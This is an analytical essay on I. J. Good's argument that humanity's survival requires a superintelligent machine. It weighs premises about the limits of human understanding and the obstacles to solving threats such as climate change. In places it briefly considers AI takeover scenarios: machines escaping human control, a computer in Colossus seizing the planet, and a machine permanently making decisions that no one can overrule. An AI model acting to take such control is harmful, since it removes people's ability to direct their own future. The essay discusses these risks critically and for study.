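# Does human survival depend on building a mind greater than our own?

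## The argument and where it came from

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that humanity will not last unless it builds a machine more intelligent than any human being. The British statistician I. J. Good gave an early statement of this view in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The reasoning is roughly that humanity must solve certain problems to survive, some of those problems are too hard for human minds, and a better mind could solve them, so people should build one soon.

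Good defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Most writers now use the similar term *superintelligence* for an artificial system much better than the best human minds in nearly every field. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world tyranny that nobody could ever overturn. *Species continuity* is humanity's long-term survival, though writers dispute whether non-human successors, such as machines that outlived people and carried on their learning, would count. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking.

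### Good's reasons, and his change of mind

The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, looks to Good's life for the origin of the sentence. Good spent much of the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking center, as chief statistician to the mathematician Alan Turing. At the peak of the war the staff decoded about four thousand intercepted messages a day, far too many to break by hand, using machines that Good helped to build and run. He had therefore already seen machines help to remove a mortal danger. By the early 1960s the danger was nuclear war, and Barrat thinks Good believed that problems such as the arms race and pollution had become too difficult for people to solve unaided.

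The dates partly fit this story. In a note on the paper, reprinted in the blog post flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good dates the first of the talks behind it to October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and the first draft to April 1963. President Kennedy's assassination, which Barrat also lists as background, came seven months after that draft. But Barrat reports that Good gave a more technical origin in a 1996 interview, saying he wrote the paper after looking into artificial neural networks, computer models loosely based on the connections between brain cells.

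A biography can explain why someone believed something without giving anyone else a reason to believe it. The opening paragraph of the 1965 paper doesn't give a reason either. In the next sentence, Good turns to what engineers would need to learn about the brain. Elsewhere in the paper, in a passage that Barrat quotes, Good wrote that the machines would create social problems but might solve them, along with those due to "microbes and men". This hope about what the machines could do does not show that people could not do the same without them.

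Good gave a fuller account of what the machines would be for in a 1962 chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby, and then, for a small further increase in cost, a "baby Newton" or better. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it for a larger and far more economical design. People could then let the machines tackle all the hardest problems of science. Good expected medicine to advance enormously from month to month, with human researchers perhaps reduced to a secondary role.

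Good also expected the machines to cause problems that they would have to help solve. He thought that eliminating disease would lead to overpopulation and that cheap robots would lead to unemployment, so the machines would need to offer useful political and economic suggestions just to compensate. The argument about survival depends on whether the machines would remove more danger than they add. Good assumed that they would, but he gave no estimate.

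I. J. Good's treatment of politics is odder, and hard to take at face value because he liked to joke. He wrote that the machines' suggestions would have to be sensible and would also have to come in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". The joke reflects a real difficulty, since a correct answer to a political problem changes nothing until people act on it. Good wanted there to be eventually a single machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to merge, which he called a possible route to world government. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

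Two passages in the same chapter weaken the later claim that survival *depends* on the machine. In the first, Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He thought it probably did not, but said that if it did, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with specially bred men and women of genius. He therefore allowed that a machine is not the only conceivable source of greater intelligence. In the second, a note at the end of the chapter, the editor warned that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. The editor added that human scientists might have an advantage where the useful clues come from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, looks weak today, but the general worry does not depend on it.

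The 1965 paper added speed and urgency. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities would also be better at designing machines, and its successors would be better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

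Later writers took up Good's argument for an intelligence explosion but mostly dropped his sentence about survival. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument and starts his quotation at the definition of the machine. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, starts his at the same place. The two claims are logically separate, since one can accept that building a sufficiently clever machine would cause an explosion and still think humanity would survive without such a machine.

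Good himself came to doubt the sentence. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat obtained a copy from Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it Good recalled the opening of his 1965 paper, noted that he had written it during the Cold War, and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings.

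The earlier papers suggest a more gradual change than the late U-turn Barrat describes. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already written that handing the problems of science over to machines might lead to "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, which people now call alignment. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers and mentioned a scheme for "press-button peace" built on computerized cooperation between states. So the fear of extinction was there from the beginning, alongside a hope that states would cooperate. By 1998 that hope had gone. In 1962 he had imagined the machines ending the rivalry between nations at a summit conference, but now he thought this rivalry would stop anyone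 from restraining the machines.

Others had reached that position before him. In Dennis Feltham Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, which Luke Muehlhauser (2012) includes in a history of early ideas about the risks of AI, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the computers improves itself until it controls the planet. Vinge argued in 1993 that work would continue even if every government feared the result, because each advance brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. He also complained that Good had not followed his own idea to its most disturbing consequences, since a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

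Good's 1998 note is two or three sentences long and states a suspicion, so it would be wrong to treat it as a refutation. Even if the suspicion is correct, much of the original argument could still hold. Competition between states is a reason to expect that people will lose control of the machine, but it has no bearing on whether humanity's problems are too hard for human minds. Someone could consistently believe that people need the machine to survive and that it will kill them. Similarly, Vinge's claim that somebody will build the machine regardless doesn't imply that anybody needs it.

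### The seven premises

Good's sentence compresses a number of steps. Spelled out, the argument needs the following premises.

1. Some problems lie beyond human understanding.
2. The problems on which human survival depends are among them.
3. Nothing short of a superior machine would raise human ability enough in time.
4. Such a machine would find solutions.
5. People could tell its good solutions from its bad ones.
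6. People could rely on the machine without losing what they meant to preserve.
7. Building the machine is less dangerous than going without it.

The strong conclusion drawn from these premises is that human survival requires superintelligence, and that people therefore have good reason to build it and rely on it. A weaker conclusion is that AI would help humanity with some of the problems that threaten it. The strong conclusion needs much more argument than the weak one, but discussions often move between them as if they were the same claim stated more or less cautiously.

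The strong conclusion needs every premise on the list. If some problems exceed human understanding, but they are questions in pure mathematics or about the ultimate nature of the mind, then the second premise is false and humanity could go on indefinitely without answering them. If the problems of survival are too hard for people as they now are, but better tools, better institutions or Good's specially bred geniuses would bring them within reach soon enough, then the third premise is false and the machine is one option among several.

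The next three premises are about whether the machine would help. If it found no solutions, survival would not depend on it, because humanity would be lost with or without it. If it produced both sound and unsound solutions and nobody could tell them apart, a government following its advice might cause the disaster it was trying to avoid. The sixth premise covers a less obvious failure, in which the solutions work. For example, a machine could end war permanently by making every military decision itself, with no later generation able to overrule it. Human beings would still exist, but on the definition given above this might be an existential catastrophe, since people would have permanently lost the power to direct their own future.

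Let *p* be the chance that humanity survives over the long run without the machine, and *q* the chance that it survives if people build it. The seventh premise says that *q* is greater than *p*. This would be redundant if survival strictly required the machine, because *p* would then be zero and any machine with the slightest chance of working would be worth building. But nobody has shown that *p* is zero, and an argument that assumed it would be assuming its conclusion. Since *p* is unknown, the premise needs its own support, and *q* has to include the chance that the machine itself causes the catastrophe. Good's word "early" also complicates the comparison. People who go without a machine now could still build one later, when they may know more about alignment, so *p* has to include that possibility.

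Doubt accumulates quickly over seven steps. A reader who gives each premise a probability of 0.9, supposing the earlier ones true, should give all seven together 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. At 0.8 each, the result is about 0.21. These numbers are illustrative, and a low product would not by itself show that the strong conclusion is false, because there may be other routes to it. One replaces the first premise with a milder one: perhaps people could understand every problem of survival given a few centuries of work, but do not have that long. This is probably the most defensible version of Good's thought, though it depends almost entirely on the third premise. It also makes the machine a way of saving time, whereas the original made it a way past a barrier that no amount of time would remove.

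The weak conclusion requires only that some AI system finds some useful solutions, that people can check the ones they use, and that the system does more good than harm. It does not require a problem beyond human understanding or a system superior to people. Evidence for the weak conclusion therefore supports the strong one much less than it may seem to. If a program cuts the time needed to design a vaccine, AI has clearly helped. But people have also made progress against a threat with a tool much narrower than a superior mind, which if anything counts against the claim that only a superior mind would be enough.

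### The argument in current debate

*Why They Disagree* (Özgecan Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers some evidence on how people make the case today. It covers episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except for two that were unavailable. The podcast consists of long interviews, and many of the guests discuss AI. Two language models independently broke each guest's remarks about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model settled the differences. The same three models then grouped the chains of reasoning that relied on the same causal story.

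One group of chains on the optimistic side, six from five speakers, is recognizably Good's argument. As Koçak and colleagues summarize it, humanity faces existential threats from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, climate change and other sources. Superintelligent or advanced AI can identify, neutralize or solve these threats, and AI can augment human intelligence to address problems beyond current human capability. AI is therefore more likely to help humanity avoid destroying itself than to cause that destruction.

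Measured against the seven premises, this summary falls well short of the strong conclusion. Its second step is the fourth premise, that the machine would find solutions, and its final claim is close to the seventh, since it weighs the danger of AI against the danger it removes. "Beyond current human capability" is much milder than "beyond human understanding", because better training or more research can change what people are capable of. The summary doesn't rule out other ways of raising human ability, or address whether people could check the machine's answers or what they would give up by relying on it. The phrase "superintelligent or advanced" leaves open how intelligent the machine has to be. Most of the difficulty lies in these missing steps, though perhaps some of the five speakers would supply them if asked. In about three quarters of all the conclusions that Koçak and colleagues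 studied, the supporting argument left at least one premise unstated.

These five speakers are a small group, and the larger optimistic groups reason quite differently. The study found 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. Among the optimists, ten speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and eight held that the danger comes from human misuse of AI rather than from AI acting on its own. The largest pessimistic group, with fourteen chains from twelve speakers, expects a misaligned superintelligence to eliminate humanity. All these counts come from one podcast whose host chooses the guests, so they show that some people now defend the argument, but they are weak evidence of how common it is among people who work on AI. The extraction seems fairly reliable. Two doctoral students compared 200 of the chains with summaries of what the speakers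 had said and accepted 196 without reservation, though this check did not cover the later grouping by causal story.

Koçak and colleagues place the survival argument under a broader question, whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor. Four speakers on the optimistic side say that machines could carry life of earthly origin, and a human legacy, beyond the planet even if biological humans die. Two speakers on the pessimistic side make nearly the same forecast, that machines will last over cosmic timescales and people will not, but they regard this as the end of humanity rather than its continuation. Good's sentence is easier to defend if machine heirs count as a form of survival, but many people would not call that the survival of man.

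This kind of disagreement over values is not typical of the debate, according to the study. Koçak and colleagues traced opposed conclusions about existential risk back to the points where they first diverge. About two thirds of those points were claims about causes or forecasts, and only about a tenth were judgments of what is good or bad. Most of the seven premises are also claims about what would cause what. The sixth is the exception, since it depends on what people want to preserve.

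The same catalogue contains a reply to Good from an optimist on his own side of the debate. This speaker argues that narrow AI systems, built for particular tasks, are easier to verify and control and can solve the high-value problems, so there is no need to create superintelligence. The speaker therefore accepts the weak conclusion and uses it as a reason to reject the strong one.

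## Are there problems that human minds cannot understand?

The first premise of Good's argument is that some problems lie beyond human understanding, which can mean different things. It may mean *cognitive closure*, where the structure of a mind prevents it from ever forming the concepts a problem requires. It may mean a *practical limit* of time, memory, attention or numbers, which more resources could in principle raise. Or it may mean a limit that applies to every reasoner, including machines.

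How much the premise supports Good's argument depends on which of these kinds of limit is meant. If human minds cannot understand a problem but some other possible mind can, only that other kind of mind will solve it, which is a strong reason to build one. If the limit is practical, a faster or larger mind would help, but so would paper, computers and more colleagues. If no reasoner could solve the problem, a superior machine would fail too.

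### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) gives the usual definition of cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property of the world, or to a theory, if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. McGinn illustrates this with an imaginary mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. Such a mind could never conceive of an atom, so it could never explain anything that depends on atoms. But it might still notice that ice melts and wonder why, so a mind may be able to state a problem that it cannot solve.

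McGinn's candidate is consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must account for conscious experience, and that people could look for it through introspection or by observing the brain. Introspection acquaints people with their experiences but does not show how these depend on the brain. Observing the brain reveals things laid out in space, and no spatial property seems the right sort of thing to explain an experience. McGinn thinks inference will not help either, since scientists introduce theoretical concepts to explain their data, and explaining data about the brain's physical workings never requires the missing property.

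This last step is open to doubt. Researchers could use correlations between brain states and reported experiences as data, and it is not obvious why every concept introduced to explain those correlations would fail. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, finds McGinn's three main arguments for closure inconclusive.

Even if McGinn is right, his example gives Good's argument little support. McGinn says in a footnote that a large increase in general intelligence would not remove this kind of limitation. Our descendants could have much bigger brains and still be stumped if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. A mind that succeeded would have to think about the brain roughly as people think about numbers, without relying on either faculty. McGinn calls closure *relative* if some possible mind could solve the problem and *absolute* if none could, and he would not be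 surprised if the closure here were absolute. A machine could be much better than people in nearly every field without being able to form concepts this way, and one that had learned its concepts from human writing might well lack the ability.

The linguist Noam Chomsky makes a more general case, dividing open questions into *problems*, which human minds are in principle equipped to solve, and *mysteries*, which they are not. *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014) gives the example of a rat in a prime-number maze. In a later version, *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* describes a maze whose rule is to turn right at every prime number. A rat can learn complicated mazes, but no amount of training will get it through this one, because it lacks the concept of a prime and cannot acquire it. Chomsky regards it as a truism that people have similar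 limits. The genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also keep it from growing wings, and he sees no reason why thought should be different.

The astronomer Martin Rees comes closest to stating Good's premise. In Confluence's *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, he suggests that people may be unaware of concepts crucial to a full understanding of physical reality, much as a monkey is unaware of Darwinism. Some insights might therefore have to wait for a post-human intelligence. Rees makes this suggestion tentatively, and it concerns the physical world rather than human survival. Rees (2010) also expected post-human minds to have limits. They might find string theory easy and still be baffled by mysteries that people cannot imagine.

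### The inference from animals

Chomsky and Rees both argue that because every other species has problems its members cannot grasp, and the human brain is also an evolved organ, there are probably problems that people cannot grasp. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) reject this conclusion in *The end of science?*, but they report another argument for it from the psychologist Steven Pinker. He argues that natural selection produces economical solutions to the problems an animal's ancestors faced, and human ancestors did not need to understand the universe to have children.

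The strength of this inference depends on how closely people resemble other animals in the relevant respect, and the evidence on that is mixed. Cantlon (2024) compares human thought with that of other primates and concludes that people differ from them in general ways, across many kinds of mental task, rather than through a single special ability. This might mean only that people have the same abilities to a greater degree, in which case we would expect human understanding to be limited too, though less than theirs.

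Fitch (2014), in *Toward a Computational Framework for Cognitive Biology*, describes something more like a difference in kind. People readily find nested structure in a sequence, but experiments suggest that most other species lack this tendency. When people hear "the dog that chased the cat ran away", for example, they understand that the dog ran away. This requires a memory that can set an unfinished item aside and return to it. In the theory of computation, a machine with one such memory is weaker than a general-purpose computer unless it also has unlimited paper that it can write on and consult in any order.

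Boudry and colleagues draw a similar comparison between an adding machine, which has rigid limits, and its descendant, the digital computer, which can run any program that doesn't demand infinite resources. Other animals may resemble the adding machine and people the computer. To show how inferring mental limits from biology can go wrong, they imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting the Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors find a species that evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and conclude that it will never understand curved space-time or quantum physics. Human biology has hardly changed since then, but physicists now understand both.

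The story shows that a plausible argument from evolution would have been wrong about two subjects, but not that people can understand every subject. Physicists know about curved space-time because they were able to work it out, and a subject that nobody could work out would never appear on a list of successes. Nobody can identify what people are missing the way a person can identify exactly what the rat is missing. Evidence for closure would therefore be hard to find even if closure were real.

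Chomsky's truism that a mind with a definite structure has limits is probably correct. But a general-purpose computer also has a definite structure, and in principle it can compute anything that any other such computer can. The truism shows that human minds have a limit somewhere, but not that a differently built mind could get past it. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) complains that it remains unclear how human genes constrain scientific theories, and that writers often jump from the existence of some constraint to closure. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, another defender of closure discussed by Boudry and colleagues, held that any finite thinking system must have thoughts it cannot think. If he was right, this also applies to a superintelligence.

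### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) starts from the claim that all thinking is a form of computation. Any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can carry out the computations of any other, and Deutsch takes the human brain to be such a computer. He concludes that people can think anything that an artificial general intelligence, a machine able to think as generally as a person, can. The only differences are in speed and memory, and technology can equalize both.

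Deutsch answered Rees in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that the forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces. He argues that if what people supposedly lack is speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If people lack something that no such aid could supply, then Rees is claiming that part of the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch regards as little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

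The other mind might, however, have specialized hardware for concepts that people lack. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch said that any special piece of brain tissue works by sending signals and changing the concentrations of chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job for someone born without it.

Chomsky objects that infinite is not the same as limitless, since English has infinitely many sentences and none of them is Greek. This is a good reply to the argument that endless progress must eventually reach everything. It is weaker against the argument from computation, which says that a universal computer can do whatever any other computer can.

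A more serious difficulty is that people can carry out a computation without understanding it. One commenter on the forum post says that, with an endless notebook and endless time, he could probably work out a gigantic value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, without understanding the result. Similarly, if a superintelligence solved some problem, Deutsch's premises imply that a team of clerks could work through its program by hand, given time, but none of them would necessarily understand the solution. Deutsch himself treats explaining as more than computing, so a theorem about what computers can compute doesn't establish that people can explain everything.

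The charge of supernaturalism is weaker still. Rats cannot grasp prime numbers, but that does not make the numbers supernatural, and McGinn insists that the property he thinks people cannot grasp is an ordinary natural one. Deutsch makes a better argument when he tells Patel that anyone who claims something is impossible must explain why, since otherwise one could make the same claim about anything. This is a stronger objection to the claim that people cannot understand a particular problem than to the claim that such problems may exist.

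Patel also argued that some people cannot do tasks as simple as finding the expiry date on a driver's license, so it is hard to believe that everyone could understand quantum computing. Deutsch attributed most such differences to culture and motivation. Patel may well be right, but Good's premise does not depend on whether everyone can understand a problem, because humanity can solve it if some people, working together, can understand it.

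Deutsch's argument also allows for problems that people can understand in principle but would take too long to solve. He told Patel that people could not solve some instances of the traveling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a number of cities, within the age of the universe. And if equalizing speed and memory requires attaching new hardware to the brain, somebody has to invent that hardware first.

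### Picturing and representing

Boudry and colleagues make a more modest reply to the pessimists. They distinguish *representational access*, the ability to develop an accurate scientific account of something, from *imaginative understanding*, an immediate, intuitive grasp of that account. A mathematician can calculate how many edges and faces a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, has without being able to visualize one. Pessimists often conclude that a theory is beyond us because we cannot picture what it describes. McGinn, for example, says that the correct theory of consciousness is out of reach, and supports this partly by describing how bewildering the question is to think about.

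Quantum mechanics is their main example. The standard form of the theory describes a physical system by a *state vector*, a combination of the different results that a measurement might give. Each possible result has a complex number attached to it, which has a direction as well as a size. Squaring the size gives the probability of that result. The directions affect whether two contributions to the same result reinforce each other or cancel out. Ordinary probabilities never cancel, and nothing in everyday life behaves like this. Physicists can also write the theory without state vectors, using functions that look more like ordinary probabilities but sometimes take negative values. Neither version is easy to picture, yet the theory's predictions are extremely accurate.

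Boudry and colleagues add that the limit on what people can grasp intuitively can shift with experience. Physics students begin by trusting the mathematics, but experts can often tell what sort of answer to expect before doing the full calculation, by analogy with ordinary waves and other branches of physics.

People can also understand more by dividing the work. Probably no single scientist understood every detail of the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, but the scientific community did. Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims a problem is beyond human understanding must show that no combination of instruments, notation, computers and colleagues would bring people closer to a solution. Nobody has shown this for any problem, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

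For survival, being able to represent a problem usually matters more than understanding it intuitively. An engineer can calculate the path of an asteroid that needs deflecting without any intuitive sense of why masses attract. Chomsky's account of the history of physics supports this. Newton considered it absurd that one body should act on another across empty space, and Chomsky thinks that physicists never overcame the absurdity but lowered their aim from an intelligible world to intelligible theories about it. If gravity is a mystery in Chomsky's sense, people can evidently predict eclipses without understanding it.

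Quantum mechanics was chosen as an example because it is a success, so it does not show that human understanding has no limits. Boudry and colleagues accept that people may never fully represent some areas of reality. They argue that reaching a limit would probably feel like sinking into a swamp, with each step harder than the last, rather than running into a wall. They cite the physicist Max Planck, who thought that every advance in science made the next task harder, and the falling productivity of research in some fields fits that view. Slowing progress could still be a serious problem if people had to solve something by a certain date.

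### Time, memory and attention

One practical limit is how many items people can hold in mind at once. In a 2001 review of the experimental evidence, the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that the limit is about four when people can't rehearse the items or group them together. A familiar phone number or chess position may count as a single item, and this is part of expertise. But many problems involve far more than four items. Ten factors that may affect one another make 45 pairs, and if each can be present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations.

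Writing gets round this by moving the items out of the head. Few people can multiply two four-digit numbers mentally, but on paper the job becomes sixteen single-digit multiplications and some addition. At each step the person needs to remember only a couple of digits and a carry, and the page holds the rest. Computers also carry out the steps. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, calls the results "externalized deductions" and argues that they escape the limits of short-term memory. Climate scientists, for example, could not follow the interactions of air, ocean and ice unaided, so they write down the rules and let a computer apply them.

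Even with these aids, somebody has to decide what to write down, and a person who sees only a few parts of a problem at a time may miss a connection between two of them. Some problems also grow too quickly for any computer to check every possibility. A traveling salesman visiting 25 cities has about 3 × 10²³ possible round trips, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would take nearly ten million years. Mathematicians have found much better methods than checking every route, so a clever method can sometimes solve a problem that speed alone can't. A superior mind might find more such methods, but people might too, and these practical limits don't show which would find them first.

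### Limits on every reasoner

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop, then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Problems that no program can solve in every case are called *undecidable*, and a superintelligence running on a computer could not solve them in every case either.

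Undecidability is less of a limit in practice than it sounds. People and machines can often settle particular cases of an undecidable problem. Deutsch points out to Patel that if a law of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists could still write the law down and study the function's properties, but they could not calculate some of the law's predictions.

Chaotic systems can be predicted only so far ahead, even when their rules are simple and fully known, because small differences at the start grow rapidly. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some fixed size. If better instruments measure the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely, the error needs about ten more doublings to reach that size, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the forecast lasts about 20 days longer. Measurements a million times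 more precise would add about 40 days. To add a whole year, they would have to be about 10⁵⁵ times more precise.

Greater intelligence would not remove this limit on forecasting. A superior machine could correct mistakes in the forecasting model, and it could predict averages, such as how warm a typical July will be, because averages do not depend on the exact state of the air today. It might also find a way to protect people from a storm without knowing when it will come. But if a plan for survival required a detailed forecast of a chaotic system years ahead, the machine would do little better than the people who built it.

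Lack of data is a similar obstacle. In *What are the limits of human understanding*, Rees describes a distant future in which the expansion of space has carried almost every galaxy over a horizon. An astronomer living then, however intelligent, would have no light from those galaxies to study.

The first premise is justified in its weaker form, that some problems are too hard for people to solve in the time they have. Hardly anyone would deny this, but the limits here are time and resources, and people have been extending both since they learned to write. The stronger claim is that a better mind could solve some problems that people never could, however long they worked and whatever aids they used. This may also be true. Chomsky and Rees give some reason to take it seriously, and Deutsch does not refute it. But nobody has produced an uncontroversial example, and a superintelligence might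 be unable to solve McGinn's candidate either.

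## What keeps threats to survival unsolved

The second premise of Good's argument is that the problems humanity must solve to survive are among those that exceed human understanding. If we accept the first premise only in its weaker form, that some problems are too hard for people to solve in the time they have, we still need to show that survival depends on solving such problems. A threat can also persist because people know what would remove it but fail to agree on doing it, or do not care enough to pay for it. In those cases, a better mind could tell them little that they do not already know.

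### Five bottlenecks

A *bottleneck* is the missing element that keeps a problem unsolved. Five kinds cover most cases.

- *Understanding*: nobody knows how the danger works. Early nineteenth-century doctors could not stop cholera because they did not know that it spread through water.
- *Prediction*: people know how the danger works but not when or where it will strike. Geologists can explain earthquakes but cannot give the date of the next one.
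- *Invention*: people know what they need, but nobody has made it. Researchers know which virus causes AIDS and still have no vaccine against it.
- *Coordination*: people have a solution, but it requires many parties to act against their separate short-term interests. Fishing fleets empty a sea that all of them would like to keep full.
- *Motivation*: someone could act alone but does not care enough to do so. A town that can afford a higher flood wall puts it off every year.

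A rough way to tell these bottlenecks apart is to imagine that the world received a complete and correct solution to a threat tomorrow. If the threat would soon disappear, the bottleneck was intellectual, meaning a lack of understanding, prediction or invention. If governments would carry on as before, the bottleneck was coordination or motivation. Many threats have several bottlenecks, and removing one achieves little while another remains. The second premise requires that the decisive bottleneck is intellectual and that people cannot remove it themselves.

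### Asteroids, ozone and smallpox

Protecting the Earth from asteroids requires finding them early and pushing them off course. In 1998 the US Congress told NASA to find at least 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids a kilometer or more across, which could cause a global disaster. NASA now estimates that it has found about 95 percent of them, and it knows of none that will hit the Earth in the next century. It has found a little under half of the estimated 25,000 that measure 140 meters or more, any of which could devastate a region. Congress wanted 90 percent of those found by 2020, but NASA missed the deadline largely because nobody had paid for a suitable telescope, so the remaining gap is mostly due to a lack of motivation.

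A small push can deflect an asteroid if it comes early. Changing an asteroid's speed along its orbit by one centimeter per second puts it, after ten years, roughly 9,500 kilometers from where it would have been, which is more than the Earth's radius. In September 2022 NASA tested the method by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 meters wide that circles a larger one. *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact* (Thomas et al., 2023) reports that the crash shortened the asteroid's orbit of nearly 12 hours by 33 minutes, give or take one. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. Debris flying off the surface pushed the asteroid several times harder than the spacecraft did, an effect nobody could have calculated reliably without the test.

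Protecting the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light, was at first a problem of understanding. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up to the stratosphere and break apart in sunlight, releasing chlorine. Each chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, gives it up in a later reaction, and can then react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues reported a seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that was much larger than anyone had expected from the theory.

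Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled why the ozone hole was forming over Antarctica. They could agree to cut CFCs without a full explanation, but each country needed a reason to join rather than let the others bear the cost. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund set up in 1990 helped poorer members pay for substitutes. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) simulated a world without the treaty and found that two thirds of the ozone would have been destroyed by 2065.

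Smallpox took far longer, although the vaccine came early. Edward Jenner tested it in 1796, but the disease was still infecting more than ten million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified eradication program. By then researchers had developed a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a simple forked needle that needed less vaccine per person. Health workers also learned that they could stop an outbreak without vaccinating everyone by searching for cases and vaccinating the people around them. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the program during the Cold War. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

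All three successes required real intellectual work, and humans did it. But these cases show only that humans can overcome some serious threats. The threats that remain are a better test of the premise.

### Climate change

Most estimates put the chance that climate change will end humanity very low, but it is a useful case because its causes and progress are well documented. Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what governments have promised with what their temperature goals require. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the latest assessment puts global emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. UNEP has concluded that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot. On the best path it still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century.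 This path requires emissions to fall by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035, but they would fall by only 11 to 15 percent if governments kept all their current pledges.

Even if governments also carried out the pledges they have made conditional on outside help, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes a year above this path and 6 billion tonnes above a path that keeps warming below 2°C, according to the UNEP text reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) puts warming in 2100 at 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if governments honor their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets.

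A year earlier, UNEP had expected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming if governments honored their pledges, according to the abstract in University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*. In The Straits Times' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action, UN chief warns*, Anne Olhoff, an author of the new report, blames the worse outlook on upward revisions of past emissions and the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. The withdrawal was a political decision that no climate model would have prevented.

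The climate scientist Johan Rockström, quoted in Lebanon24's *العالم أمام 4 سنوات حاسمة.. تحذير أممي من كارثة مناخية*, says the problem is now a lack of political decisions, not of scientific evidence. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, calls the emissions gap "a leadership gap" in The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). The technical record supports this view, although we might expect it from two men who are urging governments to act. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts made at the time of the Paris Agreement, and average emissions growth has fallen from 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent since 2016.

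A simple example shows why the decisions are hard. Imagine a hundred equal countries, each able to make an emissions cut that costs it $1 billion and prevents $5 billion of damage, spread evenly over the whole world. If every country makes the cut, each pays $1 billion and avoids $5 billion of damage. But a country that acts alone pays $1 billion and avoids only $50 million of damage, and it benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it makes its own. So each government does better by waiting for the others, even when it understands the problem perfectly. Real countries differ in size and can gain in other ways, such as through cleaner air and cheaper electricity, which is partly why some do act.

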